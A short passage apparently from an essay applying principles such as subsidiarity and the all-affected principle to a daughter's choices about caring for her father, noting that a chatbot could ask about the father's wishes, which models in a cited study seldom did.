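All six rules let the daughter choose how long and how blunt her answers are, since that affects nobody else. None requires a national or worldwide opinion on whether a month is too long, unless the all-affected principle covers everyone who might conceivably be affected. Under subsidiarity, Gârbacea's test and the three tiers, a wider unit should stop her from leaving her father without food or medicine, and she should have considerable freedom within that limit.

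The rules differ on whether her father should have a say in the month or only be protected from harm. A chatbot can help without settling that question. It can ask the daughter what he wants and whether she has talked to him about it, which the models in Mishra and colleagues' study seldom did.
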